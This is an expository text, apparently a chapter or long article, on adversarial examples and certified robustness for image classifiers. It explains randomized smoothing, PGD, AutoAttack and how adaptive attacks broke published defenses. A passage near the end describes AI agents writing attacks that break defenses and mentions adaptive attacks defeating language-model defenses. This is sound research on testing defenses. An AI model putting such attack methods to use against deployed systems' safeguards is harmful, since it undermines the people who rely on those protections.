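Even if a defense scores well under attack, a better search for adversarial inputs might lower its score. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by proving that individual predictions are robust, which makes it a certified defense. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version that became standard in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

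A_train is ordinary training with random Gaussian noise added to the images. The noise has standard deviation σ, which sets its typical size per value. The defender adds it because a network that has only seen clean photographs may not recognize very noisy ones. A_test then turns the trained network f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, where ε is Gaussian noise

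The model g classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Dai and colleagues abbreviate this test-time step as M(x + ε), which looks like a single prediction on one noisy copy. However, the deployed model uses the vote, and the proof applies only to that model. A model that made a single noisy prediction would be much worse. If f recognizes a cat in 90 percent of the noisy copies, a single prediction is wrong one time in ten, whereas the vote is right.

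Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the vote, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. In practice, the defender assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

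Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99 percent of the noisy copies come out as "cat." The certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. This covers the ℓ2 attack space of radius 0.5, so an attacker restricted to that space cannot change the answer. If only 90 percent come out as "cat," the certified radius is about 0.32, which does not cover the attack space, so an attack may or may not exist.

When the attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but if the shift is small compared with σ, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. The proof rests on this overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that the base classifier that would lose the most votes from such a shift is one whose boundary between classes is a plane at right angles to the shift. Even for that classifier, the share of "cat" votes after a shift of size s is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve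 to the left of z. In the example with 99 percent, a shift of 0.5 leaves at least 63 percent of the votes for "cat." The bound is tight, because beyond R some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer.

The defender never runs an attack while training this defense. Knowledge of T enters through the noise. Gaussian noise yields a guarantee in the shape of an ℓ2 ball, and the defender chooses σ to suit its radius. More noise can certify larger radii but makes images harder to recognize, as the 2019 results on ImageNet show:

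| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 43% | 63% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 43% | 81% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 56% | 88% |

The certified error is the share of test images that the vote either gets wrong or cannot certify out to the radius in the first column. It is an upper bound on the robust error. In the first row it is 51 percent, so no attack procedure within radius 0.5 can push the robust error higher. The attacker may also leave an image unaltered, so the robust error under the ideal attack is at least the clean error of 33 percent. Both bounds are uncertain by a few points because Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet test images.

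Papers don't always distinguish the robust error from a bound on it. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) defines "certified test error" as the share of test images for which some change within the radius leads to a wrong vote. This is the robust error under the ideal attack. Because this error is hard to compute, the paper also estimates it from certified radii.

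Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the vote is an estimate. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower estimate of p_A, which left at most a 0.1 percent chance that a given certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, this method cannot certify a radius larger than about 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares instead.

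Plain prediction takes much less computation than certification. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened for 12 percent of images with 100 copies and 1 percent with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain by moving an image to a point where the vote is nearly tied, even inside the certified radius. The single-attack game has no separate outcome for abstaining, so a defender who uses this procedure has to decide whether an abstention counts as an error.

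### The surrogate-loss objection

Besides its lack of proof, adversarial training has a less obvious weakness in the loss it uses. The game is usually scored with the 0-1 loss, but both halves of the min-max problem replace it with cross-entropy, a convenient surrogate. Robey, Latorre and others argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Robey develops the argument in the dissertation.

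Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so a defender who reduces it also lowers an upper bound on the error rate. Increasing cross-entropy, as an attacker would, raises that bound but may leave the error rate at zero.

An example with ten classes, adapted from Robey's, shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker can choose between two altered versions of a cat picture:

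- Version A makes the model unsure about everything. "Cat" gets a probability of 0.11, one other class gets 0.09 and the remaining eight get 0.10 each. The answer is still "cat," and the cross-entropy is 2.21.
- Version B gives "cat" 0.49 and "dog" 0.51. The answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses version A and fails, even though version B would have succeeded. A defender who trains on version A then learns nothing about the weakness that version B exposes.

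Robey's remedy is to give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class, the attacker computes the model's score for that class minus its score for the correct one. If this difference is positive for any wrong class, the model's answer is wrong. In the example, using the probabilities as scores, the largest difference is −0.01 for version A and 0.02 for version B, so the attacker chooses B. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy. The players' underlying interests remain opposed, but they now optimize different functions, which is why Robey calls the training problem a non-zero-sum game.

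The resulting attack, BETA, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most damaging result. This takes nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 on ImageNet, while ordinary adversarial training needs one. Robey proved that maximizing the new objective finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, but only if each search reaches the true maximum, which gradient searches don't guarantee.

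Robey tested the remedy on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and a perturbation limit of 8/255. For each model, Robey compared the best version, chosen on held-out images, with the version at the end of training. The attacks were ten-step PGD and APGD, a more refined gradient search.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best version | Under PGD, best → final | Under APGD, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|
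| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 46.7% → 39.9% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.7% → 45.4% | 44.3% → 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 50.0% → 48.7% | 45.3% → 45.3% |

BETA's clearest gain over PGD is at the end of training. Models trained with PGD suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines as training continues. With BETA the decline almost disappears. But with ten steps each, the best versions of the two models are almost equally accurate under APGD, so stopping PGD training at the right moment already gives most of the benefit. The 20-step BETA model does better by about one point, but the experiment has no 20-step PGD model to compare it with.

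BETA can also be used to test trained models. On nine leading models from RobustBench, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it used less computation. An existing targeted version of APGD was as close to AutoAttack's estimates, or slightly closer, on all nine. Since AutoAttack includes that targeted search, the objection applies more to how researchers train models than to the scores in the ranking.

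Theorists have studied the related question of whether, in problems with two classes, a defender who drives the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum also does so for the worst-case error rate. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) reviews the result that no convex loss has this property for every data distribution. Convex losses include the two-class form of cross-entropy.

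The known counterexample is unusual, however, because both classes are spread evenly over the same ball, so the input carries no information about the label. The ball's radius equals the attacker's limit, so the attacker can move any input to the center. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time. One that changes its answer only at the exact center is always wrong under attack, yet it can bring the surrogate loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. Frank calls such cases atypical and proves bounds on how quickly the error approaches its minimum in the others.

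These results are reassuring about cross-entropy but don't answer Robey's objection, because the attacker's mistake in the cat example requires at least three classes. With only two, the input that maximizes cross-entropy also most favors the wrong class.

### More and better training data

The defender can also change what A_train learns from. CIFAR-10's own training set is small, so Bartoldson and colleagues used synthetic images from image generators. They adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, using seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

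L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

In this formula, A is a fitted constant, not the defense algorithm. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on image quality, so poor images can limit robustness no matter how many the defender generates. According to the fit, better images also mean that a larger share of any extra computation should go to data.

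Bartoldson and colleagues' record model trained on 300 million synthetic images and improved on the previous best by about three percentage points. The formula predicts a plateau near 90 percent accuracy under attack. Even reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. In a small test, people also scored about 90 percent on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the record model, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels.

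Most large vision models are never adversarially trained. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether large amounts of ordinary data make them robust anyway. They compared 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six families of attack: random changes of color and contrast, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric masks, object manipulations, common image corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings of the same classes. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack.

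On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. But larger models also tend to have larger training sets, so some of the apparent effect of data is due to model size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points per tenfold increase, while the effect of model size was still 12.5. Over the whole range of training sets, the 3.2-point estimate implies an improvement of about 13 points from data, and the 0.46-point estimate implies about 2.

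Careful selection of training images seems to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images and had a success rate of 10.3 percent. SigLIP models nearly matched it, but with about 155 times as much data. Many CLIP models, trained on image and caption pairs from the web, were less robust than the size of their training sets would predict. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curation. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust.

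The attacks in this study also differ greatly from those in the single-attack game. They have no limit on the size of a change. The masks follow preset patterns and the color changes are random, so neither attack searches for the worst input for a particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the same trends would hold against gradient-based attacks.

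## The attacker's move: searching for the worst permitted change

An attack space need not be defined by a distance. In a patch attack, the attacker may completely repaint one small region of the image, and the attack's strength is the size of that region. For any attack space, Dai and colleagues consider the ideal attack P infeasible to find, so the attacker in their game chooses a procedure P̃ that approximates it.

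The ideal attack is hard to find because of the model, not the attack space. If the model is simple enough, the attack can be worked out by hand.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Suppose a classifier separates two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. It computes the score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and predicts the sign of that score. The margin, y × (w·x + b), is positive when the prediction is right.

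An attacker who changes the input by δ changes the margin by y × (w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ). Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others are. The attacker can therefore choose them one at a time. The worst choice for value i is to move it by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which costs the defender ε × |wᵢ|. Over all the values, this adds up to

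worst margin = y × (w·x + b) − ε × ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |wₙ| is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. This is the exact form of the ε × m × n estimate from the panda paper, since ‖w‖₁ equals the average size of a weight times the number of weights.

For example, let the weights be 3, −2 and 1, the constant −1, and the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) with label +1. The score is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.5, so the classification is correct with a margin of 0.5. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 6.

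| Limit ε | Margin the attacker can remove | Worst margin | Answer under the ideal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Right |
| 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.02 | Right |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.10 | Wrong |

In the last row, the altered input is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The same change maximizes both the 0-1 loss and cross-entropy, because neither loss increases when the margin increases. The result depends on the type of attack space as well as its strength. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker does best by changing each value in proportion to its weight, which lowers the margin by ε × ‖w‖₂. Here ‖w‖₂ is √14, or about 3.74, so an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 lowers the margin by only about 0.37 and the answer stays correct.

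A defender with a linear classifier can therefore compute the robust error on a test set exactly, without running an attack. It is the share of test inputs whose margin is smaller than ε × ‖w‖₁.

### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the others, so the attacker can no longer choose the changes one at a time. The usual substitute is PGD, the search that adversarial training runs inside its training loop. With an ℓ∞ limit, it starts at a random point x₀ in T(x) and repeats one update many times:

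xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

The sign of the gradient ∇L shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The search moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection, Proj, then resets any value that has left its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

If a pixel's original value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and the limit is 8, it can range from 92 to 108. With a step of 2, a pixel that starts at 105 moves to 107 and then to 109 if the gradient keeps pointing up, and the projection resets it to 108. With an ℓ2 limit, the search steps along the gradient itself and the projection shrinks the whole change. If the change has length 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the projection multiplies every part of it by 0.625.

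On the linear classifier, this search finds the ideal attack. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so each value moves to the end of its range that increases the loss and stays there. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, this takes at most eight steps. On a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, and the search can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss even when T(x) contains a higher one. Attackers therefore often repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest loss.

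PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network that computes very large scores for each class before converting them into probabilities. The probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to exactly zero. Without a gradient to follow, PGD barely changes the image.

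PGD began to work on this network when Croce and Hein divided all of its scores by a constant. The division doesn't change any of the network's answers, so it can't change how robust the network is. Without the division, even an improved version of PGD left the network with 79.7 percent accuracy, close to its 81.3 percent on unaltered images. A combination of attacks lowered the original network's accuracy to 40.2 percent.

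### Why a measured robust error is a lower bound

Every input that P̃ submits lies in T(x), and the ideal attack picks the worst input in T(x). So for each test pair, the loss under P̃ is at most the loss under P. Averaging over all the pairs gives

robust error under P̃ ≤ robust error under P

In the linear example, suppose that every test input has a margin of 0.5 and that ε is 0.1. The ideal attack then fools the classifier every time. An attacker who moves each of the three values by 0.1 in a random direction succeeds only if all three directions are right, which happens one time in eight. This attacker would measure a robust error of 12.5 percent, although the true figure is 100 percent. With 20 random tries per input, the measured error on the same model would rise to about 93 percent.

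A failed test is therefore more conclusive than a passed one. Suppose the threshold δ_r is 50 percent. If some procedure reaches an error of 60 percent, the ideal attack reaches at least 60 percent, and the defender has lost, apart from sampling error in the test set. If the best procedure so far reaches 40 percent, the robust error under the ideal attack could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. The defender has beaten an attacker who uses that procedure but could still lose to one with a better search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes the same asymmetry, in which one successful method is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while the defender must show that no method succeeds.

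A certificate gives an upper bound on the robust error, which can be close to the lower bound from an attack. Croce and Hein attacked a network for handwritten digits whose accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32 percent under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96 percent. The robust error under the ideal attack must therefore lie between 6.04 and 6.68 percent, though few networks have bounds this close together.

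The lower bound needs more care if the model is random. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a randomized classifier that misclassified an unaltered image between 5 and 10 percent of the time by chance. Trying a few thousand random changes per image brought its measured accuracy on digits below 50 percent, mostly because each try was another chance for a random error. An attacker who may submit each image only once can't rely on these repeated chances. To get a valid lower bound, a tester has to choose the altered image first and then score it with fresh random numbers.

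### Defenses that fell to better searches

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers repeatedly defeated defenses that had passed earlier tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts the sequence, which began when Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they examined. A detector is a defense that tries to recognize and reject altered inputs.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why detectors can look good at first. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed kind of input, which a detector can learn to recognize. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, as in the single-attack game, the inputs change with the model, so the detector has no fixed kind to learn.

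Athalye and colleagues then studied nine defenses that the 2018 ICLR conference, a leading machine-learning meeting, had accepted. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design of the defense deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. They found three ways in which this happens and a countermeasure for each:

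- **Shattered gradients** come from operations such as rounding, which have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defense to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if a smooth stand-in had replaced the troublesome step. If the step only cleans up the image slightly, the stand-in can be "do nothing."
- **Stochastic gradients** come from random changes to the input or the network, which make each gradient unreliable. The attacker averages the gradients from many random draws.
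- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long chains of computation, such as a defense that repeatedly adjusts the image before classifying it. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the search no longer has to pass through the whole chain.

With these methods, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partly, reducing accuracy to 5 percent or less for five of the seven. The other two defenses, which did not obfuscate gradients, both used adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 47 percent, in line with its original claim.

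An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. According to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers tested almost no new defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this testing was adequate, they chose 13 defenses from recent leading conferences and circumvented all of them, mostly with attacks simpler than those in the original papers and without inventing any new technique. They aimed to reduce each defense's accuracy substantially below what its paper claimed, not necessarily to zero.

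One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, is designed to obfuscate gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Changing the input by less than 0.1 percent can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient at one point can't be used to predict the loss on the next plateau. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a claimed accuracy of 50.0 percent on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit.

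Running PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 did not help much, because the search found adversarial examples only by luck. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. With this average, 100 steps reduced the network's accuracy to 0.16 percent. Adversarial training alone would have given much higher accuracy under attack, so the added defense had made the network less robust.

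Another of the 13 detects altered images by adding random noise and checking whether the scores shift more than usual. This works against standard attacks because the images they produce have scores that shift detectably under noise. PGD tends to produce images on which the network is unusually confident, and searches for the smallest successful change stop at the boundary between classes, where a little noise changes the answer.

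Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector caught 17 percent of these images, compared with its claimed detection rate of 71.4 percent. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, the network misclassified every image and the detector caught none.

More recent tests follow the same pattern. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examines AI agents that read web-shop pages and clean up the images before looking at them. Against attackers who didn't know about the cleaning, agents that compressed each image as a JPEG were right 40.0 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell to 8.3 percent against an attacker who knew about the compression and used a smooth approximation of it. The test was small, but the uncertainty ranges of the two figures do not overlap. *The Attacker Moves Second*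 (2025) reports similar results for language models, where adaptive attacks fully or largely broke 12 well-known defenses.

### Hardness inversion as a warning sign

A tester who has no better attack can still find signs that the current one is failing. An attacker with more options can do everything that a weaker attacker can, so under the ideal attack, the stronger one never causes less damage. If the measurements show the opposite, the stronger attacker's search must have missed something. Gilmer and colleagues call such a reversal hardness inversion. Athalye and colleagues list several results that should raise suspicion:

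- A one-step attack causes more errors than a search with many steps.
- A black-box attack causes more errors than a white-box attack.
- A much larger limit barely increases the number of errors, or an attacker with no limit at all falls short of 100 percent.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient search found none.

When Croce and Hein tested the k-winners-take-all defense, the best of their three white-box attacks reduced accuracy to 32.3 percent, while a black-box attack that used no gradients reduced it to 20.4 percent. One of the white-box attacks found no successful changes, leaving accuracy at 79.3 percent, the same as on unaltered images. The white-box results alone would have considerably overstated the defense's robustness.

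Running an attack with a very large limit is a useful test of the attack because we sometimes know in advance how low the accuracy should fall. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray. A fixed classifier gives one answer for that gray image, which is right for only about a tenth of the digits. An attack that leaves accuracy far above 10 percent at this limit has failed, even if it seems to work at smaller limits.

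The absence of these signs proves little. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in the original evaluation of the noise-based detector, yet they reduced its detection rate to zero. That evaluation reported few figures besides detection rates, so few of its results could have shown an inversion.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein thought that many evaluations failed because researchers had to tune their attacks by hand for every defense. Their solution, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any one of them succeeds:

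- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins with steps twice as large as the limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
- **Targeted APGD** uses the same search with a different loss and aims at one wrong class at a time.
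- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. It succeeds if that change lies within the limit.
- **Square Attack** is a black-box method. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and sees only the model's scores. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

The loss in targeted APGD addresses the vanishing gradients that very large scores cause. In its basic form, it depends on the ratio

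(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the three highest scores are 10, 8 and 5 and the correct class has the highest, the ratio is (10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = 0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the ratio at 0.4 but makes the probability of the correct class indistinguishable from 1. The attacker tries to make the ratio negative, which means the answer is wrong. The targeted version uses the score of a chosen wrong class in place of the highest other score and adjusts the denominator. AutoAttack repeats this search for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

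The four attacks complement each other because they fail on different models. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, all from recent papers on defenses. For all but one model, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. In the exception, the accuracy AutoAttack found was only 0.03 points higher than that from an evaluation that used 180 random starts of 200 steps each.

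Adversarial training again held up fairly well. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 47.0 percent to 44.0 percent, while several newer defenses with higher reported accuracy fell below 44.0 percent.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's current standard tool, but Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimal test for new defenses. On the k-winners-take-all defense, AutoAttack lowered accuracy from the reported 52.4 percent to 18.5 percent. That discredited the reported figure, but Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy to 0.16 percent with an attack designed for a similar network. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated," because no single strategy worked on all 13 defenses they studied.

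A defense can also pass AutoAttack because its design doesn't fit the attack's assumptions. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines networks with extra "dummy" classes, each paired with a real class. If the network picks the dummy for "cat," the defender counts the answer as "cat." AutoAttack pushes an image away from the real class, but the image often lands in the paired dummy class, which still counts as correct. Without needing more computation, an attack whose loss pushes the image away from both classes at once lowered the accuracy of one such CIFAR-10 model from 57.2 percent under AutoAttack to 31.3 percent.

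### Attacks written by AI agents

The judgment that adaptive attacks cannot be automated dates from 2020, when no AI system could read a defense's code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how well AI agents do this. The agents are language models that can write, run and revise programs without help. The best combination of agents broke 87 percent of exercise-style defenses and 37 percent of real-world ones.

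Carlini, Rando and colleagues describe the set-up in detail in an earlier version from March 2025. The benchmark contains 75 defenses for image classifiers. Twenty-four come from a self-study course whose teachers had rewritten published defenses to be as simple and readable as possible. The other 51 are research code from 46 papers. To find them, the researchers searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 with suitable code, but they could not get most of that code to run within a few hours.

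For each defense, the agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change them, such as 8/255, and must return altered versions within that limit. The task suits automation because a program can score it without human judgment by running the defended classifier on the altered images and counting the errors. The earlier version counts a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

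The earlier version also reports lower success rates, because it covers only single agents and came out before Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the conference version:

| Attacker | Version | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Conference, July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
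| Best combination of agents | Conference, July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

Much of the gap between exercises and real code comes from ordinary programming problems. The agents worked in four stages: run the defense, make it differentiable so that it yields gradients, try a one-step attack and extend it to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real-world defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so it failed on 29 before it could attempt any attack. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. A defense that survives because it is hard to run has not been shown to be robust.

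The rule for counting a defense as broken is also rough. One adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's comparison has an accuracy of 86.1 percent on unaltered images and 41.5 percent under AutoAttack. The network would count as broken because 41.5 is less than half of 86.1, although the original paper had claimed only 46.2 percent accuracy under attack. The percentages in the table therefore measure how often agents cut accuracy by more than half, which is not quite the same as how often they refuted a claim.

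Published papers had already broken some of the 75 defenses, so a model's training data might have included the solutions. But giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve its results in March 2025, which suggests that prior knowledge contributed little at that time. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, cheap enough for a researcher to run an agent against every new defense before publishing it.

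These scores date from 2025, and agents have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed attack algorithms, tested them and built on the results without human involvement. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones, though the targets were language models rather than image classifiers.

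## How the winner is decided: two error thresholds

An attack procedure, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, yields only an error rate. To turn error rates into a verdict, Dai and colleagues compare two averages with two thresholds. Under the ideal attack, a model M has these two errors:

- clean error: C(M) = E[ℓ(M(x), y)]
- robust error: R(M) = E[max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y)]

The defender wins if C(M) ≤ δ_c and R(M) ≤ δ_r. In an actual round, the output of P̃ replaces the maximum, so the measured robust error can be lower than R(M).

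### Why robust error is at least clean error

Suppose that T(x) contains x itself, as every ℓ2 and ℓ∞ ball does. The largest loss in T(x) is then at least the loss at x:

max over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y) ≥ ℓ(M(x), y)

Averaging both sides over the data distribution gives R(M) ≥ C(M). The attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so attacks never lower the defender's error.

The clean threshold δ_c matters only if it is below the robust threshold δ_r. If a task allows 15 percent clean error and 10 percent robust error, any model that meets the robust threshold has a clean error of at most 10 percent, so it also meets the clean threshold.

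The proof fails if T(x), the set of permitted inputs, does not include x itself. The game allows this. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) requires only that T(x) is never empty. For example, if every permitted image had to contain fog, a model trained mostly on foggy pictures could do better under attack than on the original images.

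A weak attack procedure can also make the measured robust error lower than the clean error, as the one-step attack from the panda paper did for Robey's network. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) traced this effect to its cause in an ImageNet network they had trained against the same attack. The network correctly classified 76.6 percent of unaltered images, but 88.7 percent of images altered by the attack by up to 8/255. Its measured robust error was 11.3 percent, less than half its clean error of 23.4 percent. With a δ_c of 25 percent and a δ_r of 15 percent, the defender would win on the measured errors, although the ideal attack causes at least 23.4 percent error.

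Kurakin and colleagues call the cause "label leaking." The attack uses the correct label to compute how to change the image, and a single step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to identify the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that didn't use the correct label. Accuracy was then 77.3 percent on unaltered images and 73.4 percent under attack.

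Leaking can also go unnoticed. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the digit classifier from the panda paper and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, but the attack caused so many other errors that the error rate was still higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

An attacker can restore the order by comparing the altered image with the original and submitting whichever causes the larger loss, though this doesn't improve the search.

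### What each threshold rules out

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is immune to attack. If two classes are equally common, its clean error and robust error are both 50 percent, so it would satisfy a robust threshold δ_r of 50 percent, but a clean threshold of 10 percent rules it out. With ten equally common classes, both errors are 90 percent, so any δ_r below 90 percent rules it out even without a clean threshold.

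The robust threshold alone only ensures that clean error is at most δ_r. That is a weak limit when δ_r has to be high, as it does on CIFAR-10, where the top model in RobustBench's ranking still has a robust error of about 26 percent under AutoAttack. Without a clean threshold, a model that misclassified a quarter of ordinary images could count as equally good.

The robust threshold excludes models that are accurate only when they are not attacked. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, an ordinary ImageNet network had 78.3 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 1.8 percent after a many-step attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

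### Which threshold pairs the toy filter can meet

In the toy spam filter, feature 1 is right 95 percent of the time and the attacker can't change it, while feature 2 is right 99 percent of the time but the attacker can flip it. Suppose the defender uses feature 2 with probability q, drawn afresh for each message, and feature 1 otherwise. The attacker makes feature 2 wrong on every message, which does no harm to the attack when the filter happens to use feature 1. The errors, in percent, are therefore

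- clean error: 5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 5 − 4q
- robust error: 5 × (1 − q) + 100 × q = 5 + 95q

On a graph with clean error on the horizontal axis and robust error on the vertical axis, these filters form a straight line from (5, 5) to (1, 100). Each one-point reduction in clean error adds 23.75 points of robust error.

| Probability q of using feature 2 | Clean error | Robust error | Verdict at δ_c = 4.5%, δ_r = 10% |
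|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | Loses on clean error |
| 5.3% | 4.8% | 10% | Loses on clean error |
| 12.5% | 4.5% | 16.9% | Loses on robust error |
| 50% | 3% | 52.5% | Loses on robust error |
| 100% | 1% | 100% | Loses on robust error |

A clean error of 4.5 percent requires a q of at least 12.5 percent, while a robust error of 10 percent requires a q of at most 5.3 percent, so no q achieves both. No other filter does either, provided that the classes are equally common and the features err independently. The fixed rule that trusts feature 1 when it points to spam and feature 2 otherwise has errors of 3 and 52.5 percent, the same as q = 50%. The defender could also sometimes contradict both features when they agree, but at best this adds almost 19 points of clean error for each point of robust error it removes. No filter can therefore get below the line, and the defender can win only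 at threshold pairs on or above it.

### "With high probability"

A natural way to make the words "with high probability" in the winning rule exact is

Pr[C(M) ≤ δ_c and R(M) ≤ δ_r] ≥ 1 − γ

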